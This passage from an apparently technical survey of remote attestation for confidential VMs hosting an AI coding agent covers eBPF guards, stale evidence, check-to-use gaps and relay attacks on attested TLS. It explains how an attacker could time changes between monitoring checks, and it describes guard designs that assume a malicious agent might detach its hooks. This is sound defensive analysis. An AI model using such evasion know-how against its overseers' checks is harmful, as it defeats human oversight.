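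The launch measurement covers the kernel, the initial boot image and the kernel's command line. A script in the boot image checks the root file system, which is read-only and contains all of the system's eBPF programs. A process called the policy enforcer then installs two guard programs. The first intercepts operations on eBPF programs and allows only the enforcer to list, load or update them. The second stops all processes except the enforcer from opening the files that hold logs, policies and evidence.

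A recorder collects evidence, and a reporter signs it with a key it generates at startup. The hardware's attestation report includes the public half of this key, so the verifier can trace later signatures to the measured VM. Each signed package includes a nonce from the verifier.

The launch measurement identifies the enforcer and the guards, and the guards prevent other processes from replacing the filters. A program hash alone cannot give the customer this chain of reasoning. The second guard's own policy is a list of numbers identifying protected files, stored in an eBPF hash map, so the customer relies on the enforcer's code to fill that map correctly.

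The guards identify the enforcer by its process ID, which is weak identification because Linux reuses process IDs. If an attacker with administrator rights could kill the enforcer, they could start new processes until one received the enforcer's old ID. The guards would still be in place and would treat that process as the enforcer.

#### Threat model and uses

Galanou and colleagues distinguish the cloud provider, the service provider that owns the VM, the owners of the workloads in it, and the end users. When one party prepares the VM, the others trust only the processor and AMD's security chip on the host. Either provider may have tampered with the kernel or the boot image. Once the VM is running, the threats include malicious changes by the service provider or cluster administrators, attacks from other workloads in the same VM, interception of network traffic, and replay of old reports.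 The design trusts the cluster management software but not its administrators.

The threat model excludes denial of service, side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from effects such as timing), and attacks that return a VM to an earlier state or run diverging copies of it.

Galanou and colleagues demonstrate the system in two settings. The first is a service that builds software from source code. IMA logs the files that each build uses, while an eBPF program watches for git commands and records the repository's address and the exact version. The reporter then signs the finished program, its bill of materials and the logs together. If an attacker redirects the build to a copy of the repository with altered code, the log should show the different address or version. The eBPF program detects git by inspecting commands, so it would not log code fetched another way.

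In the other setting, several customers share a VM and configure it after it starts. The enforcer applies a configuration from the kernel's command line, for example to set up remote logins or disk encryption, and the recorder hashes the files that changed. Customers can later add policies for their own workloads and request evidence about those workloads without seeing other customers' activity.

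The recorder handles files, policies and the enforcer's commands. For the coding agent, it could show that the enforcer ran the command to install the firewall rules, but it would need another component to read the rules and maps back from the kernel.

#### Overhead

The tests ran on a server with a 16-core AMD processor:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Check of a 2.6 GB root file system at startup | 2.63 seconds |
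| Installation of the eBPF guards | 0.16 milliseconds |
| IMA during builds of OpenSSL, an encryption library | 3.4% slower with 8 parallel builds, 58% with 64 |
| IMA during builds of the Linux kernel | About 5% slower with one build, 62% with 64 |
| Request for the startup evidence | 5.9 milliseconds |
| Request for fresh evidence on a workload with 12 small files | 12.2 milliseconds |

The git-tracking program added a negligible delay, even with 64 parallel builds. This supports recording only what a particular verifier needs, whereas IMA logs activity across the whole system. But the two methods collect very different amounts of evidence, so the comparison doesn't show that an eBPF replacement for IMA would add as little delay.

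Opening a protected file took 1,053 microseconds on average with the guards and 1,130 without them. An additional check cannot make a file open faster, so something else must have differed between the runs. The guards probably add little delay, but the test did not measure it. The paper also reports response times below 3.6 milliseconds with up to 128 simultaneous requests, which is hard to reconcile with the 5.9 milliseconds its breakdown gives for one request.

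### Sending all traffic through an attested guard

An operator can also keep the eBPF program simple and put the complicated decisions in a separate machine. Wu, Zhang and colleagues at the games company Roblox propose this in *Grimlock* (2026) for AI agents that communicate across different clouds.

Each agent runs in its own confidential VM. A second confidential VM on the same host runs the guard, a proxy that serves the agents there. eBPF hooks in the agent's VM redirect all its traffic to the guard, so the developer doesn't have to change the agent's code. A message between two agents then goes through these steps:

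1. Agent A opens an ordinary network connection, and the eBPF hooks send it to the local guard.
2. The local guard opens an encrypted connection to the guard on agent B's host.
3. The responding guard supplies hardware evidence tied to that particular connection, which helps to prevent relay attacks.
4. A verifier checks the evidence against the operator's policy and issues a scope token, a short-lived credential that states what agent A may do.
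5. The guard on agent B's host checks the token and the connection, decrypts the message and passes it to agent B.

Wu and colleagues assume that the agent may be malicious and may try to avoid the guard or gain more permissions. They also treat the host's network as untrusted. Their attestation covers each VM's startup and the software that enforces the policy.

The three-page workshop paper reports no performance measurements and no attempts to break the system, so "no-bypass" is an untested design goal. The design also depends on hooks inside the agent's own VM. An agent that gained administrator rights there could try to detach the hooks and send traffic directly. Guards on other hosts should still reject its messages because they would have no valid token, but ordinary internet servers don't check for tokens.

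This distinction matters for the coding agent because the operator could install a guard in front of its package mirror, but not in front of the commercial model provider's API. For the API connection, the customer would depend on the guard on the agent's side, and would need to see that guard's allowlist, the hooks in the agent's VM and any maps that control them.

### Checking the kernel around the filter

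An attacker who controls the kernel can leave the eBPF program untouched and alter the code around it. The MITRE draft therefore asks for evidence about the kernel's own structures while the VM runs:

- A SHA-256 hash of the system-call table, which lists the kernel functions that handle requests from programs. An attacker might replace an entry to intercept, say, every request to open a file.
- A SHA-256 hash of the interrupt table, which tells the processor where to continue when hardware or software interrupts it.
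- The list of loaded kernel modules, which the verifier compares with an allowlist.
- A deeper check of pointers and other structures in kernel memory, which requires specialised software.

The verifier compares the system-call table with a hash taken at startup. A published hash would not match, because Linux normally loads its kernel at a random address each time it starts, which changes the addresses in the table. The comparison can reveal tampering that happens after the startup hash is taken, but not tampering before it. On 64-bit x86 processors, Linux stopped using this table to direct system calls in 2024, so an attacker on a newer kernel would have to change other code, which the hash doesn't cover.

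Spina and colleagues disclose a further gap. Linux includes kprobes, ftrace and tracepoints, which let an administrator attach code to functions or events in the running kernel. Developers use them for debugging and performance analysis, but an attacker with enough privileges can use them to redirect execution without changing the two tables or the module list. To find such hooks, the measuring software has to list the active ones and compare them with an approved set. The draft recommends this check for comprehensive coverage and requires products that omit it to disclose that.

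eBPF programs are not kernel modules, so the module list does not include them either. An operator could pass the first three checks while the coding agent's filter was detached or its map had extra entries. Fuhriman (2026), in *MITRE's New Framework*, reports that Invary, one of the companies behind the draft, has seen malicious activity go unnoticed in security tests because somebody had disabled the eBPF program that logged system calls. Invary has a commercial interest here, but the scenario is plausible for any filter that an administrator can detach.

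The MITRE draft allows a verifier to monitor applications in a "learn mode", in which unexpected behaviour causes an alert but does not withdraw trust. This is useful while an operator works out what its agent normally does. A customer who receives an overall alert should find out whether the verifier is still in this mode, because in this mode the agent could make an unapproved connection and keep its access to the customer's decryption key.

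## How evidence goes stale

Suppose the customer checks the coding agent's VM at nine in the morning, finds nothing wrong, and sends the key to its source code. The agent then works all day. The evidence describes the VM at nine o'clock at the latest, so the customer could be misled in three ways:

- Replay: the operator presents evidence that the VM signed last week, when it still had the approved firewall rules.
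- Later change: the evidence was correct when the VM signed it, but somebody has changed the rules since.
- Outdated verdict: the verifier approved the VM, and the customer still relies on that approval although the evidence behind it is now too old.

Replay has a good cryptographic solution. Changes made after the VM signs its evidence are harder to address, because someone can change the rules a millisecond later. The IETF's *RFC 9334* notes that this race is always possible and that a verifier can only shorten the gap to an acceptable length.

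### Timestamps, nonces and epoch IDs

The same document describes three ways to establish when a machine produced its evidence:

| Method | What a valid value shows | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The machine signed the evidence at the stated time | A trustworthy, synchronised clock |
| Nonce | The machine signed the evidence after the verifier sent the nonce | A number that nobody could predict |
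| Epoch ID | The machine signed the evidence after a distributor sent out the ID | An honest distributor and prompt delivery |

If evidence carries a timestamp, the VM can send it without waiting for a request. But in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area and under the host's control. A dishonest host could set the clock a day ahead, collect evidence dated tomorrow, and present it tomorrow after changing the rules.

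With a nonce, the verifier relies only on its own clock. If the verifier sends the nonce at 09:00:40 and receives the signed reply at 09:00:41, the VM must have signed it within that second, since an older report could not contain a number the verifier had not yet chosen. The verifier must also remember each nonce and refuse to accept it twice. *PRA-TLS* used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of protocols, to show that its verifier accepts only nonces it has issued, and each only once. The proof assumes that the kernel and the measuring software are intact.

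Epoch IDs suit large fleets because the verifier doesn't have to keep a separate nonce for each machine. A distributor regularly sends the same ID to every machine and verifier, and each machine includes the latest one in its evidence. However, an attacker who delays the distributor's messages to a verifier can keep it in an earlier epoch, so it accepts evidence from before a compromise as fresh. The IETF points out that a transport that detects missing or reordered messages does not prevent this. A nonce is the better choice for one customer and one VM.

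### New signatures on old measurements

A nonce shows that the signature is new, but the signed hashes may be old. Suppose the VM's measuring program hashes the firewall rules at 09:00:00. The verifier sends a nonce at 09:00:40, the VM signs its evidence at 09:00:41, and the verifier approves it at 09:00:42. The nonce shows that the signature is at most two seconds old, but the hash of the rules is 42 seconds old. If somebody opened the firewall at 09:00:10, the evidence would still match the approved rules.

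The verifier can calculate a limit on the measurement's age if the VM also reports how long it held the measurement before signing:

age ≤ (time of approval − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement)

In the example, this gives a limit of 2 + 41 = 43 seconds, which is one second too high because the verifier can't determine when during the exchange the VM signed. The VM reports the 41 seconds, so the limit is only as reliable as the software that reports it.

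A launch measurement describes how the VM started, so it remains correct however long the VM runs. But the customer wants to know the current firewall rules, and a hash of those rules can go out of date if they change. Both hashes can appear in the same evidence under the same nonce, so the customer has to know when each was taken.

The VM could instead take the measurement after the nonce arrives. In *PRA-TLS*, the measuring software receives a request, hashes the application's code, combines that hash with the nonce, and has the TPM sign the result. A program could hash firewall rules the same way, but the customer still wouldn't know which rules were in force between requests.

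### The check-to-use gap

Suppose the verifier sends a nonce every 60 seconds and the VM measures its rules each time. An attacker with administrator rights adds a rule that allows all traffic and removes it 15 seconds later. If the attacker picks the moment at random, the chance that a check falls within those 15 seconds is 15/60, or a quarter. After ten such changes at random moments, the chance that a check has caught at least one is 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94%.

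Software in the VM can easily observe a regular schedule of checks, so a competent attacker would loosen the rules just after each check, restore them just before the next, and never be caught. With one check a minute, the attacker has about 59 seconds each time, enough to send about 74 megabytes at 10 megabits per second. That is roughly half the compressed source code of the Linux kernel. A stolen password fits in a single packet, so no practical interval between checks would protect it.

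Unpredictable checks help somewhat. If they come at random times, once a minute on average, each 15-second change has a 1 − e^(−15/60) chance of detection, or about 22%, and the attacker cannot lower that chance by choosing when to make the change. But if an outside request triggers each check, an attacker who notices the request can restore the rules before the measuring program reads them, since restoring four rules takes milliseconds. The measurement therefore has to start without warning, on a schedule that the attacker cannot read.

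The VM can also measure itself more often than it reports. Torrisi's switch, for example, measures its configuration every ten seconds. As long as its measuring program works properly, any change that lasts longer than that leaves a trace in the register, and a verifier that requests a report only once an hour will still detect it. Less frequent reports delay detection, but a change can escape it only by being made and undone between measurements. An attacker who knows the ten-second schedule therefore still has about nine seconds, enough time to transfer 11 megabytes.

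These figures are too optimistic for the coding agent, because one of its four firewall rules accepts all packets on existing connections. An attacker could open the firewall for one second, connect to their own server, and restore the rules. The connection would stay open, and the attacker could send data through it all day while every later hash matched. The cloud's own firewall might block this traffic, but the VM's evidence does not cover that firewall. The operator could close all connections whenever the rules change, or include the kernel's list of open connections in the measurement. The MITRE draft's sensor for outbound connection attempts would also record the new connection, unless the attacker had disabled the sensor.

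### Measuring each change before it takes effect

Polling always leaves a gap. The kernel could close it by refusing to apply any change that it has not yet measured:

1. A process asks the kernel to change the firewall rules, and the kernel prepares the new rules without applying them.
2. The kernel hashes the complete set of rules that would result.
3. It extends a measurement register with the hash and adds an entry to the log.
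4. It applies the new rules, or rejects them if it could not extend the register.

Even a change that lasted a few milliseconds would then leave an entry that nobody could erase without restarting the machine. The verifier might learn of the change late, but the attacker could not avoid leaving the entry by timing the change carefully.

IMA already works this way for programs, and its appraisal function can also check a file whenever a process reads it, as the IMA documentation explains. But the log only describes files as they were when processes opened them, and Keylime's *Attestation Security* warns against treating it as a guarantee of a file's current state. If a process opens a file for writing while another process is still reading the measured version, IMA logs a special entry. Keylime can be set to ignore these entries, which avoids false alarms but also hides a real gap between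 check and use.

Firewall rules would require more from the kernel. It would have to measure every change to the agent's network access, whether made through nftables, iptables, routes, interfaces or eBPF maps. Linux can notify a program when nftables rules change, but only after the new rules are in force. The kernel would also have to wait for the TPM to extend a register at every change. A physical TPM takes several milliseconds to do this, which is negligible for four rules but a serious delay for an allowlist that changes hundreds of times a second.

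The kernel also has to be intact, since an attacker who controls it can skip the measurement. *PS-UIE* (2026) raises this objection to existing ways of measuring programs inside confidential VMs, and moves both measurement and enforcement into a layer more privileged than the VM's kernel. It protects executable files, so an operator would need something similar for network rules.

#### Recording the time of the last change in hardware

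*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) moves this step entirely into hardware. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use".) The device's hardware detects every change to a protected region of memory and stores the time of the latest change in the region itself, so a hash of the region covers that time as well as the rest of the contents. To confirm that the contents have not changed since time t0, a verifier accepts the evidence only if the recorded time is earlier than t0.

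The security proof assumes that an attacker changes the memory at time t1, after t0, then restores the original contents and still passes the check. If the device reports the true time of the last change, that time is t1 or later, so the verifier rejects it. If the attacker reports a time before t0, the hash must match a region containing that false time. But the hardware has stored the true time there, so the attacker would have to forge the evidence, which the underlying attestation method rules out.

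A single check can therefore cover the whole period since t0, even if that was an hour ago. This is a much stronger guarantee than more frequent polling gives, but the method is hard to apply to the coding agent's VM. A running kernel changes its memory constantly, so the last change would nearly always be too recent for the check to cover a useful period. The method could work for a firewall table in its own region of memory, but TPMs and the confidential VM technologies of AMD and Intel don't record when memory last changed.

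### Intervals, silence and restarts

In the MITRE draft, Spina and colleagues accept a gap between checks and set rules to limit it. Operators may change the default interval of 60 seconds but must disclose the one they choose, so that customers can judge how old the evidence might be. Products should also let a customer request an immediate check, for example after news of an attack.

In this design, software inside or next to the TEE evaluates the evidence, and a component called the publisher sends signed verdicts to the customer. The rules for these verdicts are:

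- Each verdict has a counter that only rises. The customer rejects a verdict whose number is not higher than the last one. (The draft calls this number an epoch ID, although it works differently from the IETF's.)
- The signature covers the machine's identity, the verdict, the counter and a timestamp.
- If a machine sends no evidence for twice the reporting interval, or 120 seconds by default, the publisher declares that it has failed. The customer also withdraws trust if the publisher itself goes silent for too long.
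- After a restart, the counter starts again. The customer must discard all earlier trust and require a complete new attestation.

Treating a missing report as a failure is essential, because the host controls the VM's network connection and could drop a report that shows a problem. But an attacker can still gain time by withholding reports. If the attacker opens the firewall just after a good report, the next report reveals the change within 60 seconds. If the host blocks the reports, the machine keeps its approval for 120 seconds, long enough to send 150 megabytes at 10 megabits per second.

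A shorter limit would cause more false alarms. If each report independently has a 1% chance of being lost, two in a row from the same machine will go missing about 0.14 times a day (1,440 reports × 0.01²), or about once a week. An operator with 100 machines would then get about 14 false alarms a day, unless the machines resend lost reports.

#### Restarts

A restart clears the TPM's registers, according to Keylime, so they no longer show any earlier change. An attacker could open the firewall, steal the source code, close the firewall and restart the machine, which would then pass every check. A TPM's signed quote includes a count of restarts, so a verifier can at least detect a restart between two polls. The verifier should also keep the logs from before the restart, as in Red Hat's design for stored attestations. Neither measure recovers log entries that the verifier had not collected before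 the restart.

Restarting the counter creates a smaller problem, because an old "passed" verdict numbered 500 looks newer than a verdict numbered 3 that the publisher sent after the restart. The draft's signature does not cover a session number, so the customer has to rely on the timestamp or a new signing key. But the draft expects a new key only when the publisher restarts, and the publisher may be running elsewhere. Adding a random session number to each verdict would be a simple fix.

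### How Keylime polls and revokes

Keylime continuously attests machines that have a TPM. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes how a management program on the machine, which Keylime calls the agent, first registers the TPM's keys with a separate server. At a set interval, the verifier sends the agent a nonce, receives a quote and the logs, and checks them against its policy. If the machine fails, the verifier can notify other machines, which then stop accepting the failed machine's keys.

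The default interval between checks is two seconds, according to *ESAU* (2026). That leaves little margin, since a complete round took 1.9 seconds in Torrisi's test with 134 KB of network configuration. The ESAU protocol, which is for networks of small devices, uses an interval of 30 minutes to an hour. *ESAU* reports that earlier research offers no practical standard for choosing an interval. With checks every 30 minutes, a change that lasts 15 seconds and occurs at a random moment has a less than 1% chance of being seen.

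Keylime lets the operator set the interval between checks, the timeout for each request and the number of retries. All three affect how quickly it detects a problem, because a machine that stops responding may keep its approval until the retries run out.

#### Delay after a violation

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* describes a test in which a server ran an unapproved script. Within about three seconds, the other servers had reset their encrypted connections to that server and refused its key. A 10-megabit-per-second connection carries less than 4 megabytes in that time.

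This response protects the other servers, but it doesn't stop the compromised machine from sending data to a server run by an attacker, who has no reason to act on a revocation message. For the coding agent, the operator's package mirror could refuse further connections, but cutting the VM off from the internet would require a firewall outside the VM.

#### False alarms

*PRA-TLS* also describes a case study of Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues (2025), who found that unexpected operating system updates made sound machines fail attestation. If an update installs a program whose hash is not on the verifier's approved list, the machine fails as soon as somebody runs that program. Generating the list automatically reduces these false alarms. For example, an operator could make machines install updates only from its own mirror, and send the new hashes to the verifier before the machines install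 the updates. Ruffin and colleagues also identified five ways for an attacker to evade detection based on IMA.

Fast revocation makes such mistakes more harmful, since one unlisted hash could cut off a whole fleet within seconds. An attacker with administrator rights could also trigger revocation deliberately, by adding an unknown hash to the log and register of a machine that would otherwise pass. Keylime's threat model includes false failures as well as false passes, because one failure can cause others in systems that depend on the verdict.

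Keylime can also have the machine send evidence at a set interval, instead of having the verifier poll for it. The coding agent's egress policy would then have to allow the verifier as a third destination. Polling avoids this because the VM replies over a connection that the verifier opened.

### Chained heartbeats

A machine that reports every minute produces a long series of separate statements. If an investigator later receives them from the operator, some could be missing or out of order. Hive's *Sandbox attestation checks the box once. Then the job runs for hours* proposes linking the statements in a system called the Provenance-Bonded Sandbox. Hive is the same vendor as TheHiveryIQ, which proposed the signed manifest for eBPF programs.

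When a sandbox starts, the system signs a manifest with hashes of the container, the kernel modules, the installed packages, the graphics processor's firmware and the egress rules. A separate process then measures the same things at regular intervals and signs a report, or heartbeat. Each heartbeat has a sequence number and a hash that includes the previous one:

new root = H(previous root || root of the new measurements)

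The heartbeats form a hash chain like the one in a measurement register, except that software maintains it. If the operator removes heartbeat 57, the numbers jump from 56 to 58, and the hash in heartbeat 58 no longer follows from the one in heartbeat 56. Swapping two heartbeats also breaks the chain. A verifier can check for these changes later without access to the machine.

The chain doesn't reveal changes that are made and reversed between heartbeats. If an attacker widens the egress rules after heartbeat 56 and restores them before heartbeat 57, both heartbeats contain the approved hash and the chain stays intact. Hive acknowledges that shorter intervals catch changes sooner but add overhead. It also promises "deterministic detection at the next heartbeat", which is true only for changes still in place by then. In its sample records, heartbeat 214 comes 3 hours and 42 minutes after the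 start, so the interval is about a minute. An attacker who knew the schedule would have nearly as much time as under MITRE's default.

An operator can also delete the end of the chain without leaving a gap in the numbering. If the operator deletes everything after heartbeat 213, the record looks the same as that of a job that finished normally. The verifier therefore has to know how long the job ran, or receive the heartbeats as they happen and treat a missing heartbeat as a failure, as in the MITRE draft.

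The overhead looks acceptable. Hive reports about 6 milliseconds to sign a heartbeat, 2.4 milliseconds to verify one and 3,309 bytes for each signature. A 48-hour job with a heartbeat every ten seconds would produce 17,280 signatures, which would occupy 57 megabytes and take 41 seconds to check. These figures come from a reference implementation, and the system has not yet run on real machines. The design also depends on the measuring process, since an attacker who can feed that process false values will get a chain that verifies correctly.

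### Verdicts that outlive their evidence

A verifier's approval is convenient to reuse, especially in the passport model, where the machine carries it from one relying party to the next. Suppose the verifier approves the coding agent's VM at 09:00:42 and makes the approval valid for ten minutes. At 09:10:00 the customer relies on it to send a second repository. The approval is still valid, but the hash of the firewall rules is ten minutes old.

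The IETF recommends that the relying party check a verdict's age when it receives the verdict and again when it acts on it. Many programs check only when they open a connection and then use that connection for hours. Resuming an earlier TLS session can extend an old approval in the same way. A verdict can also become outdated even if the machine hasn't changed, for instance if the verifier has since withdrawn a reference value.

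Spina and colleagues recommend that an approval last no longer than the interval between reports, so that it expires at about the time new evidence is due. A failure at any layer immediately cancels all approvals for that machine. This works only if news of the failure reaches everyone who holds an approval.

Certificates can make the gap much longer. The IETF draft *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026) covers how a certificate authority can obtain evidence with a fresh nonce before it issues a certificate. The nonce prevents a machine from using old evidence to get the certificate. But if the certificate is valid for 90 days, a server that accepts it on the last day is relying on evidence from three months earlier.

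For the coding agent, the most important decision is when to release the decryption key, since the customer can't take it back. A failed check at noon stops further releases, but the VM still has the key it received at nine. The customer could divide the source code into parts with separate keys and demand new evidence before releasing each key. An attacker who took over the VM at noon would then get only the parts whose keys had already been released.

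## Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

A customer can use a fresh nonce and a full set of matching hashes to check the VM that signed the evidence, but not to confirm that their own network connection ends in that VM.

Suppose the operator runs two machines. Machine A is a confidential VM with the approved image and the four firewall rules. Machine B is an ordinary server with unrestricted internet access. The operator gives the customer B's address, and the exchange goes as follows:

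1. The customer connects to B and sends a nonce.
2. B connects to A, as any customer could, and forwards the nonce.
3. A measures its firewall rules and signs its evidence, including the nonce.
4. B passes the evidence to the customer.
5. The customer's verifier finds a valid signature, the right nonce and only approved hashes.
6. The customer sends the decryption key to B.

This is a relay attack. B can now decrypt the source code and send it anywhere, even though nobody forged or replayed anything and A did what its approved software should do.

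Bryan Parno described the problem in 2008 and called it the "cuckoo attack". In Parno's example, a person wants to check the computer in front of them through its TPM, but malware on that computer forwards the request to another machine with a genuine TPM. The person then receives good evidence about the wrong computer. One remedy Parno considered was a label on the computer's case with a hash of its TPM's public key. A cloud customer can't look at the case, so the evidence has to be tied to the connection instead.

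### Committing to the connection's key

TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic, begins with an exchange of messages called the handshake. The client and server each send a Diffie–Hellman value, and both use these values to calculate a secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out. The server also sends a certificate containing its public key and signs the handshake with the matching private key.

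The standard defence against relay attacks puts a hash of that public key in the attestation report. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how Cocos AI, a platform for running AI computations in confidential VMs, did this until early 2026:

1. The client sends a random 64-byte nonce in its first TLS message.
2. Software in the VM generates a new key pair and requests a report whose caller-supplied data is SHA3-512(public key || nonce). The result is 64 bytes long, so it fills the field exactly.
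3. The VM sends the client a certificate that contains the public key and the report.
4. The client checks the certificate, recomputes the hash from the public key and its own nonce, and compares the result with the report data.
5. The client checks the report's signature back to AMD or Intel, and the measurements against its policy.
6. As in any TLS connection, the client checks that the server signed the handshake with the private key.

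Machine B can no longer impersonate A. It cannot sign the handshake if it presents A's certificate, and the hash in step 4 doesn't match if it presents its own. It can still relay encrypted traffic between the customer and A, but it cannot read it.

Spina and colleagues require this kind of commitment in the MITRE draft. They also advise the client to insist on the same certificate for the rest of the session, so that nobody can substitute another later. The approval applies to a key, not a host name. Because a domain can have several certificates, attesting one does not attest later connections to that domain, as Flashbots warns in *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS*.

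### When the private key leaks

Step 6 shows only that whoever is at the other end can use the private key. If B has a copy of the key, it can forward the customer's first message to A, receive A's certificate and report, and then sign a handshake that contains B's own Diffie–Hellman value. Every check then passes, and B has the session keys.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied such attacks with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to break it. They asked whether evidence belongs to a single connection. For any evidence e and secrets x and y, the requirement is:

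if a client accepts e on a connection with secret x, and a server issued e on a connection with secret y, then x = y.

They applied this test to three secrets. Level 1 is the Diffie–Hellman secret, level 2 is a key that encrypts part of the handshake, and level 3 is the key that encrypts the client's application data. Reaching a higher level implies reaching the lower ones. The customer needs level 3, because that key protects the decryption key for the source code.

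The analysis covers seven choices of report data for evidence sent during the handshake. The systems in the table come from the July slides and from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a September 2026 Internet-Draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues.

| Report data | Systems named |
|---|---|
| 1. Random number from the client's first TLS message | Meta's AI service, in its earlier design |
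| 2. Separate attestation nonce | None |
| 3. Early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | None |
| 4. Server's public key | None |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | None |
| 6. Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| 7. Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early version of an IETF draft that its authors later withdrew |

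The researchers found relay attacks on all seven. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reported that the methods did not even reach level 1.

The weaknesses behind this result differ greatly in severity. Method 1 fails against the simple relay at the start of this section, which works without the attacker stealing anything. Method 6 fails only if the attacker has the server's private key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing designs that bind the server's certificate as robust and those that bind only a nonce as weak.

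#### The assumption behind key commitment

The MITRE draft argues that committing to the public key is sound, because only the holder of the attested private key can complete the handshake and derive the session keys. This seems to contradict the ProVerif result because the two differ in one assumption. Spina and colleagues assume that the private key never leaves the attested VM, while Sardar and colleagues allow the attacker to obtain it. Miladinovic and colleagues accept that their protocol is secure if and only if the key stays in the TEE.

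For the coding agent, the assumption can fail without any attack on the hardware. Suppose the operator buys an ordinary website certificate, loads its private key into the VM at startup, and keeps a copy. The operator can then run machine B with the same key. The commitment would protect the customer from outsiders but not from the operator, whose claims the customer set out to check.

A key generated inside the VM can also be predictable. The September draft cites a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poorly random numbers while signalling success. A valid report doesn't show how the VM generated the key or whether anyone else has it, so the customer has to learn this from the code in the measured image. The MITRE draft helps by requiring operators to disclose how they protect the key.

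Sardar goes further, saying these designs give a false sense of security. That is fair for a nonce alone, but too harsh for a key that reviewed code creates inside the VM and uses for one connection. An attacker who could read such a key from the VM's memory could probably read the source code there too, and stronger binding would not prevent that. Stronger binding helps most when only the key leaks, for example through an operator's copy or a weak random number generator.

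### Evidence after the handshake

The VM can also send its evidence once the encrypted connection is open. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, propose this design. It uses a TLS exporter, a function that gives both ends of a connection the same value, derived from that connection's secrets. The VM puts this in its evidence:

H(public key || TLS-Exporter("Attestation", context, 32))

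The context contains the verifier's nonce, and 32 is the exporter's output length in bytes. The customer calculates the same hash and compares the two.

Machine B has one connection to the customer and another to A. The two connections have different secrets, so A signs a value that the customer will reject, even if B has A's private key. This holds only if the measured software in A calculates the value itself. If B could choose A's report data, as in an evidence factory attack, it could insert the value from its own connection to the customer.

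| | During the handshake | After the handshake |
|---|---|---|
| When the customer learns the result | Before the connection is ready for data | After it opens, so the client must hold back confidential data |
| Strongest binding | Level 2, according to the researchers | Level 3 is possible |
| New evidence later | Needs another mechanism or a new connection | Works on the same connection |

Evidence after the handshake suits the coding agent better, because the agent works all day and needs repeated checks. Sardar and colleagues argue that when checks must be repeated, evidence during the handshake only adds complexity. The choice is less obvious for a service with many short connections, because evidence after the handshake would add an exchange of messages to each one. *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* describes how Flashbots moved from binding a certificate to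 binding the session, then redesigned its protocol again after running into limitations.

The MITRE draft describes attestation after the handshake as proven secure against relay attacks. Sardar is more cautious in the talk abstract *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, saying that formal analysis of the new proposal is still under way. The July version of the proposal gives the exporter's label as "Attestation" in one place and "Attestation Binding" in another. If the VM and the customer used different labels, the customer would reject the machine even if it was sound.

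*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which attests sessions of existing TLS services without changes to the application, its TLS library or its certificates.

### Diversion to another genuine server

Suppose an attacker redirects the customer to machine C, a different confidential VM with the same image and firewall rules. C signs evidence about itself for its own connection, so the key commitment and exporter value both match. In this diversion attack, the evidence describes the machine at the other end, but the customer intended to reach a different one.

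Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF proposal allow diversion because they send evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. The client checks what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker who compromised one TEE anywhere could therefore use it against every client that accepts the same software.

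Diversion can harm the coding agent's customer even if nobody has compromised C. The cloud firewall is outside the VM, so C could have identical hashes but much looser firewall rules.

Checking an ordinary certificate along with the evidence stops an outsider from diverting the connection, but not the operator, who can install valid certificates on both machines. To guard against the operator, the customer needs evidence tied to a particular machine, much like Parno's label. AMD's reports can contain a chip identifier, but the customer also needs a trustworthy list of the right chips. The September draft notes that participants in the IETF discussions have raised this question. *TEE Anchor* proposes instead that an organisation vouch for its own machines.

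### The vendors' replies and the IETF's work

The researchers notified Cocos AI's developers in October 2025, and the developers publicly acknowledged the attack in February 2026. The vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, followed in March with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors, and an attacker must obtain the temporary TLS key to exploit it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) listed no known exploitation on 27 March.

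Version 0.9.0 switched to an exporter and reached level 2, according to Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. In August the company published two more advisories, each rated 9.1. One concerned clients that could accept AMD evidence with empty or missing report data. Nothing then ties the report to the connection, and no binding method helps if the client skips the comparison.

Edgeless Systems published an advisory about relay attacks in July. In September, Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its TLS libraries to attestation after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype. As of September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without finding the attack. Sardar notes that the review used no formal methods.

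The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attested TLS. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, limits the work to TLS 1.3 and its datagram variant, and calls for formal analysis alongside the specification. It also rules out changes to existing TLS messages. The researchers' fix for evidence sent during the handshake changes one of those messages, so it appears to fall outside the group's scope.

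As of late September, the SEAT group had adopted only a description of goals and use cases, according to the IETF's list of the group's documents. The rival protocols, one for each timing, were still individual proposals. The July version of the adopted document, Mihalcea (2026), *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, includes goals of binding evidence to the connection to prevent relay and to a machine identifier to prevent diversion.

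### Gateways and load balancers

Large services often put another machine, such as a web gateway, between the customer and the VM. The gateway may decrypt requests to filter them or choose a server by web address, and then open a second TLS connection to the VM. The customer then sees the gateway's public key, but the VM's report contains the VM's own key, so the two cannot match even if everybody is honest.

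| Path to the VM | Key the customer sees | Does the commitment hold? |
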